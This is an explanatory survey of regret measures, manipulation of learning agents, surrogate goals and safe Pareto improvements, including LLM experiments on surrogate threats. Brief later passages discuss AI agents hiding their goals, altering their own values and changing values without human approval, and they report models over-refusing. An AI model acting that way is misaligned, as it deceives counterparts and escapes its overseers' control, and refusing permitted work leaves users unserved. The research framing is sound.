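Regret is misleading against tit-for-tat because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. It compares the agent's payoff with what the agent would have earned by defecting if the opponent had not reacted to the defection. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that an algorithm can then keep its regret low by provoking responses that make every action equally bad. They describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", where the competitors are the alternative actions.

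They propose policy regret instead. This compares the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, with the opponent reacting to that action. The two measures give opposite verdicts on 100 rounds against tit-for-tat:

| Agent | Payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | 103 | 0 | 197 |

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose one opponent cooperates forever if the agent's first move is to cooperate and defects forever if the agent's first move is to defect, while another opponent does the reverse. The agent cannot tell them apart before it moves, and if its first move is wrong, it loses at least 2 points a round for the rest of the game.

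If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the agent can get low policy regret by playing in blocks. It repeats one action for longer than the opponent's memory and treats the block's average payoff as a single reward. With ten-round blocks against tit-for-tat, a cooperating block averages 2.7 or 3 and a defecting block averages 1 or 1.3, with the higher figure when the agent cooperated in the previous block. An ordinary no-regret algorithm that chooses between blocks therefore learns to cooperate. It still learns to defect against an unconditional cooperator. It also accepts an extortioner's terms, because always cooperating earns more than always defecting against that opponent too.

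*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends policy regret to games where players see only part of the state, again for opponents with limited memory. Its benchmark is the best fixed policy rather than a single action, and that policy can respond to what the agent has observed.

Two learners can have low policy regret and still defect against each other. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low regret and low policy regret can be incompatible, but that both are possible when both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few moves, as most common algorithms do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such algorithms end in mutual defection, and neither has policy regret because a few rounds of cooperation would hardly have changed the other's behaviour.

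Arora and colleagues use a single repeated action as their benchmark. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent with strategies that respond to past moves. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have vanishing regret. Two players who always defect also have vanishing regret, because neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Vanishing regret is therefore compatible with cooperation but does not ensure it.

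Liu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve low regret of this kind unless the benchmark strategy changes only slowly and neither it nor the opponent has perfect memory. Limiting players' memory to the previous round is not enough, because they can use their moves to carry older information forward. Grim trigger, for example, looks back only one round, but it keeps defecting after the first offence because it sees its own defection in the previous round.

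### How an opponent can manipulate a learner

A no-regret learner is predictable, and an opponent that knows its algorithm can plan around it. The literature calls this opponent the optimiser. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value. This is the most a leader can earn per round by committing in advance to an action or a fixed random mix of actions, when the follower plays its best response. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game this value is 1, because the follower defects whatever mix the leader chooses.

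Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that, under mild conditions, an optimiser can always earn about the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner by repeating its best commitment until the learner settles on a response. Manipulation means earning more than the Stackelberg value by a margin that does not vanish.

Low regret is enough to prevent manipulation if the learner has only two actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may not be enough if the learner has three. The table gives a version of the game that Deng and colleagues used, with the optimiser's payoff first.

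| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it cannot average more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

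Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for 1,000, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far:

1. During the first 1,000 rounds the learner plays Left. At the end, the totals are 100 for Left, −1,000 for Mid and 0 for Right.
2. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses 1 point a round, so its lead over Right lasts another 100 rounds.
3. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 900 rounds. Mid would now earn 1 point a round, but it is still making up for its early losses and only reaches 0 at the end.

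The optimiser earns 2 points in each of those 900 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. The learner's total is 0, and it has no regret because no single action would have earned more. It has also lost nothing by the strictest standard of exploitation, because 0 is the most it could have guaranteed itself.

This works against any mean-based algorithm, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total reward so far is well below the best. Exponential weights and many other common no-regret algorithms are mean-based. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) notes that finding a nearly optimal plan against exponential weights can be computationally intractable in general games. This difficulty offers little protection, however, because a plan as simple as switching once works so well.

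### Swap regret

The learner was manipulated because its totals mixed old evidence with new. Swap regret detects this. It is the total the learner would have gained by replacing each action with the best single alternative for the rounds in which it played that action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have gained 900 points, so the learner has a swap regret of 900 but no ordinary regret.

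A learner can remove swap regret by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each action. Each algorithm recommends a mix of actions, and the learner sets its overall probabilities so that it consults each algorithm exactly as often as it plays the corresponding action. When such a learner switches to Right in the example, it starts collecting fresh evidence about Right and soon moves to Mid.

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner without swap regret. They grouped the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimiser's moves form a mix of Top and Bottom. Because the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be nearly its best response to that mix. The optimiser therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to the mix in advance,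 which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other action, and so for the whole game.

Low swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if an algorithm lacks it, an optimiser can manipulate that algorithm in at least one game.

None of this helps a learner cooperate. Swap regret also holds the opponent's moves fixed, and when there are only two actions, a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. Such a learner still defects against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

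### Where the protection is weak

The proof applies to two players who know the game's payoffs and can choose freely in every round. For games with hidden information or several stages, researchers have proposed competing definitions of swap regret, and *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) compares three of them. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that when players have limited budgets, the method that prevents manipulation no longer keeps regret low, so a designer needs a separate method for each goal.

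Even in simple games, protection can take a long time. In Hartline's example, the leader earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gains a tiny amount, say 0.01, by playing Right against Up and is indifferent otherwise, so the Stackelberg value is 0. A learner that plays Left half the time against Up has an average regret of only 0.005, but the leader earns 0.5 a round. To hold the leader below 0.1 a round, the learner must bring its average regret below 0.001. If the designer sets up exponential weights for payoffs of up to 1, the standard bound guarantees this only after about 2.8 million rounds.

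Several protected learners can also be manipulated together. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of learners jointly non-manipulable if no optimiser can do better by varying its play over time than by repeating one fixed mix of actions.

Their counterexample has two learners and an optimiser, who each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 point for matching the optimiser, and the optimiser earns 1 point when the learners differ. Both learners use the same standard algorithm without swap regret. They see the same history, so they always choose 1 with the same probability p, but they draw their moves independently. They therefore differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p is 1/2.

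The optimiser's best plan is to keep both learners undecided. If it always plays 1, both learn to play 1 and it earns almost nothing. If it tosses a fair coin each round, one number gets ahead by chance and both learners lean towards it. If it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither number ever leads by more than one, so p stays close to 1/2 and the optimiser earns almost 1/2 per round.

Collina and colleagues proved that every fixed mix earns less than this by a margin that does not vanish. The margin is small. Their proof guarantees only about 0.00001 a round, and a rough calculation for the fair coin gives about 0.015. The learners also miss an obvious opportunity, since anyone who noticed the alternation could match the optimiser every time. Neither regret nor swap regret counts this missed opportunity, because both measures compare the learners only with fixed actions or fixed replacements.

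If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as one player and the two-player result would protect them. Competing sellers on an online marketplace might not trust each other enough to share them, or regulators might forbid it. Collina and colleagues constructed algorithms that protect such learners without shared randomness, but the learners must know one another's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can provide this protection in all games unless a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of finding equilibria is false.

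### When a learner gains by being manipulable

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows that removing swap regret is not always worthwhile for an agent's owner when a principal pays the agent a share of the reward from a project. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works, only whether the project succeeds.

A principal that can pay a mean-based agent only a share of the reward provably does best by offering one fixed share for part of the game and then nothing. The agent keeps working for a while after the payments stop because effort still looks good on average. In a worked example, this plan raises the principal's average payoff from 1/3 to 5/12 and leaves the agent with nothing.

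In other cases both players gain. Suppose a successful project is worth 1 and the agent has three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to agent | Chance of success | Share needed to motivate it | Principal earns at that share | Agent earns at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.53 | 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.27 |

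The principal's best fixed contract pays the agent nothing, so the principal earns 0.25 a round and the agent earns 0. Against a mean-based agent, the principal can instead offer slightly more than 80% for the first three quarters of the game and then nothing. The agent works hard until the payments stop, then makes a medium effort until the end. The principal averages about 0.30 a round and the agent about 0.15.

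The agent works at a loss in the final quarter, but the principal made such a generous offer only because it expected this. An agent without swap regret would soon stop working unpaid, so the principal would have no reason to pay it in the first place. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that both players gain in a substantial range of contract problems. In repeated auctions, by contrast, a seller can take the entire surplus of a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm.

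The principal also has to know when the game will end. If it stops paying too early, the agent's effort collapses before the last round. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that the advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks as the principal becomes less certain how long the game will last. The optimiser in the earlier three-action game also needs to know when the game will end, since the learner would switch to Mid soon after round 2,000.

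### Choosing an algorithm in advance

No algorithm is best against every opponent, but an owner can still rule some out. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) examines which ones. The learner knows its own payoffs but not those of its opponent, the optimiser. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the optimiser then plays the sequence of moves that is best for itself. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible optimiser and clearly better against at least one.

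The researchers describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run outcomes that an optimiser can bring about against it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the menu of an agent that always defects contains only outcomes in which it defects. A patient optimiser with the standard payoffs chooses mutual defection, so the agent earns 1. Tit-for-tat's menu includes mutual cooperation, which the same optimiser prefers, so the agent earns 3. But neither algorithm is better against every optimiser. If the optimiser's payoffs make it cooperate whatever happens, always defecting earns 4 and tit-for-tat only 3.

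Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that every algorithm without swap regret is Pareto-optimal. All such algorithms have the same menu, so an optimiser has no reason to treat them differently in the long run. Exponential weights and several related algorithms are not Pareto-optimal in some games, so an owner could replace them in those games at no risk. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, and an owner needs some idea of the likely opponents to choose among them.

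An owner may also want to avoid these algorithms when the opponent uses one. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) finds that a player facing a no-swap-regret learner can often earn much more by giving up the same guarantee and acting as a leader. This is true of almost every game that has no equilibrium in non-random actions.

In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) consider an owner who knows the possible opponents and how likely each one is. If the owner requires a no-regret algorithm, a computer can find the best one efficiently. The algorithm offers each type of opponent an outcome designed for it, and switches to a no-swap-regret strategy if the opponent departs from that outcome.

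Without the no-regret requirement, the search is efficient only if the game or the list of opponents is small. The exception is when the owner wants the highest payoff against the worst opponent on the list. The learner can then start with optimistic assumptions about which outcomes it can enforce and revise them whenever they fail during play. It gets close to the best possible worst-case payoff without calculating it.

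In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the no-regret requirement matters more than the search. A no-regret learner must defect almost always, so with the standard payoffs it earns about 1 against a selfish optimiser. An owner who drops the requirement can commit to tit-for-tat and earn 3, or to extortion and earn up to 3.67.

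## Agents given a substitute goal that draws threats

Regret guarantees apply to a game with fixed payoffs. An opponent can also gain by threatening harm that it would otherwise have no reason to cause. An extortioner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can only withhold cooperation, but a threatener can pick whatever would hurt the agent's owner most. In this section, exploitation means the owner ends up with less than if nobody had made a threat.

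A threat against an agent can hurt its owner in two ways. If the agent concedes, the owner gives up what the threatener demanded. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the owner suffers the harm and the threatener ends up worse off too. A surrogate goal addresses only the second loss. The designer makes the agent care about something that the owner doesn't mind losing, in the hope that opponents will threaten that instead.

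The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* named the idea in 2017 and gave an example. Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care as strongly about preventing the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter as she does about staying alive. Such spheres almost never occur on their own, so the new goal does not interfere with the rest of her life.

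### A threat with numbers

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary case. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative ads unless a business owner's agent leaves the local market. The owner could make the agent care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the competitor spending it on the ads.

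Suppose that leaving the market would lose the owner $300 and gain the competitor $300, and that the ads would do $1,000 of damage. The agent concedes with probability p, and the competitor always carries out its threat if the agent refuses. The competitor's expected gain from either threat is

300p − 100(1 − p)

| Threat | Agent concedes | Competitor gains | Owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run ads | 60% | 140 | 580 |
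| Burn money | 60% | 140 | 180 |
| Burn money | 40% | 60 | 120 |
| Burn money | 90% | 260 | 270 |

If the agent concedes to both threats 60% of the time, the competitor can switch to burning money without losing anything, and the owner saves $400. The owner still loses $180 on average, because the agent gives in to most threats.

If the agent cares too little about burned money and concedes only 40% of the time, the competitor earns more by threatening to run ads. The surrogate goal then has no effect, and the owner loses $580 as before.

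If the agent cares too much about the substitute goal and concedes 90% of the time, the competitor does switch to threatening that goal, but a threat now brings in $260 instead of $140. Another company might face $200 in legal risk for making any threat. It would have left the owner alone before, but now it has a reason to make one.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should be threatener-neutral, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. If a change hurts threateners, as a commitment never to give in would, they may punish the owner for making it. They would target the owner's original goals, since the owner decides whether to make the change based on those goals.

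Once threats target the burned money, the owner would prefer the agent to refuse them all, because refusing no longer harms the owner. But a competitor that expected this would go back to threatening ads. The agent's training reward therefore has to count burned money as a real loss, even though the game reward does not.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) study owners who have human or AI representatives play a game for them. They call a change in the representatives' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every owner at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played the original game.

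In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can send an army or only its leader. A country without an army gets −5 against one that has an army, which gets 5, so both raise armies. They then face these payoffs:

| | Other country demands | Other country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country demands | −3 each (war) | 2, other gets 0 |
| Country refrains | 0, other gets 2 | 1 each |

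In the safe Pareto improvement, both countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash between the leaders as though it were worth −3 each, when it is really worth 1 each. The other payoffs are the same as with armies, so the representatives face the same choice as before, but a clash no longer does any damage.

If each representative demanded the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how often their representatives would demand it, because neither country loses even if the representatives would never have clashed. The more often the representatives would have clashed, the more both countries gain.

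The false value of −3 is essential. If the representatives knew that a clash was worth 1, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would demand and get 1. A country that would have got 2 because the other refrained would then be worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about the representatives. First, the representatives never choose an action if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

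The owners also need to see each other's instructions. Each can then tell its representative to play the version without armies if the other side's instructions are identical, and to send an army and demand the desert otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that owners can sustain any safe Pareto improvement as a Nash equilibrium in this way, if the original game gives each owner at least the payoff it could guarantee itself.

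Some safe Pareto improvements require only one owner to change its instructions. Giving the target of a threat a surrogate goal nearly meets this condition, because the threatener only has to notice the goal and choose its preferred threat. In the ads example, the competitor's gain stays the same and the owner's loss falls, however often the agent concedes.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, examine when such improvements exist. Their players commit to actions and payments that depend on the outcome of a game with symbolic moves, then play that game. In a version of Chicken where a collision costs each player 9, they can move every payoff halfway towards 5, so that a collision is worth −2 and the strategic choice is otherwise the same. Payments between players made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated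 games. If players can also trade with an outside party, safe improvements exist in nearly every game where one player's gain is not always the other's loss.

### Building the goal into a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could concede equally to default and surrogate threats. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which people then reviewed and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The default threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Every scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending money to bake pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

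The researchers first had to give the models suitable default behaviour. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made matching trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. In the final prompt, the researchers told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones.

The researchers then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

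- A single prompt explained the goal and told the model to follow it.
- A three-step scaffold, a program that calls the model several times, had it detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the new version. Each step had a separate context, so the model did not see the original threat when it responded.
- A variant of the scaffold used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to rewrite threats.
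- Full fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats with answers written for default threats.

To measure the match, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario. They took the difference between how often the original model conceded to the default threat and how often the modified one conceded to the surrogate threat, squared it, and averaged over scenarios. Sampling noise inflates this average. Two models that both concede exactly half the time would average 0.025, as if their rates differed by 16 percentage points, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of the noise. After this correction, a value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 points.

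Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step scaffold was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its scaffold results cover only 55 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

The scaffold had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested the models on 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a fire or an art performance. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not affect the models' decisions in these situations.

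| Method | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffold | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 points |

The single prompt also changed how models responded to default threats. It lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on these scores.

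These models are old (the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024), but the scaffold does not depend on a particular model. A more important limitation is that the models could only concede or refuse. A real business might respond to a threat of negative ads by planning positive ones, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. The scenarios also supplied the surrogate threats, so the experiments did not test whether an opponent would choose to make them.

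### Would an opponent switch?

When the agent responds equally to two equally expensive threats, the competitor has no reason to prefer either. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2026 research agenda, suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper. If the agent treats burning $90 like spending $100 on ads, the competitor gains $144 if it switches to the surrogate threat and $140 if it doesn't, and the owner's expected loss is still $180.

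A discount can also make up for an imperfect match. If the agent concedes to the surrogate threat 57% of the time instead of 60%, the competitor gains only $128 from it and keeps threatening ads. To draw the threat, the agent would have to concede that often to a threat to burn just $72. So a gap of 3 points, which looks small in the experiments, could stop a surrogate goal from working.

The agent could instead concede less often to threats against the original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could backfire if an opponent ignores the surrogate goal. If the agent conceded to the ads threat only half the time and the competitor made the threat anyway, the owner would lose $650 instead of $580.

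An opponent might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as preventing ever larger spheres, so that an opponent can make a bigger threat without involving the original goal.

### Would the goal invite more threats?

An agent may not know how much each threat would harm the opponent making it, because the opponent may know more about the damage to its own reputation or how third parties would react. Baumann (2019) models this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

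Suppose one competitor would recover $50 of its ad spending through extra sales, while another would face an extra $50 in legal costs. If the agent concedes to 60% of threats, threatening ads brings the first competitor $160 on average and the second $120, while the surrogate threat, to burn $100, brings either of them $140. The first therefore keeps threatening ads. To draw its threats, the agent would have to concede to the surrogate threat 65% of the time, but the second competitor would then also gain $160, which is $40 more than it gets by threatening ads. So no single rate of conceding to the surrogate threat leaves both competitors with the same gains they would get by threatening ads.

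Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that becomes more or less vulnerable to threats as the original goal does. Burning money partly achieves this, because the agent can match the amount burned to the price of the real threat, but the amount does not account for hidden benefits or legal risks.

A surrogate goal could also make the owner's side bargain harder, since failed negotiations would do it less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might reassure an opponent. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it also makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the opponent would not take part. An agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its opponent takes part meets the first condition, but it fails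 the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the opponent would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

### Can an opponent verify the goal?

A surrogate goal, like a visible concern for a partner's payoff, works only if the opponent believes the agent has it. If the opponent thinks the goal is a bluff and threatens the original goal, the agent responds as it would have without a surrogate goal, so Baumann notes that it is no worse off. But once an agent has the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide that fact, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change beforehand or building the goal into an AI system from the start. An opponent might then verify the goal by running an accurate simulation of the system.

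The three-step scaffold would require the opponent to inspect the program and know that the owner is really using it. *Safe Pareto improvements* can also rely on commitments that others check afterwards, as in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), but a threatener has to choose a threat beforehand.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a different approach, called renegotiation, in which agents bargain as they normally would but, if they reach a harmful outcome, move to one that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper's argument that each agent would choose to take part requires agents to verify what their opponents would have done in other circumstances. Surrogate goals might require less verification, since an opponent may only have to confirm that the AI has the goal and full authority to negotiate,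 but the center lists this as an open question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that the modified agent would want to change itself again. It now cares about platinum spheres, so it has a reason to protect that concern with another surrogate goal, or to delete it to avoid threats. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its present goals, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to build this in.

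The center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that developers or early systems could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. The AI then could not adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict made it impossible to reach any human. The center proposes a narrow exception for this case, though an AI could misuse it.

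Timing may matter too, because an agent that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand has a reason to avoid provoking threats against that goal. An owner who sets the demands first, knowing that threats will do no real damage, has less reason for restraint. The center also reports that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, and it plans to test whether they make commitments that would prevent a safe Pareto improvement later.
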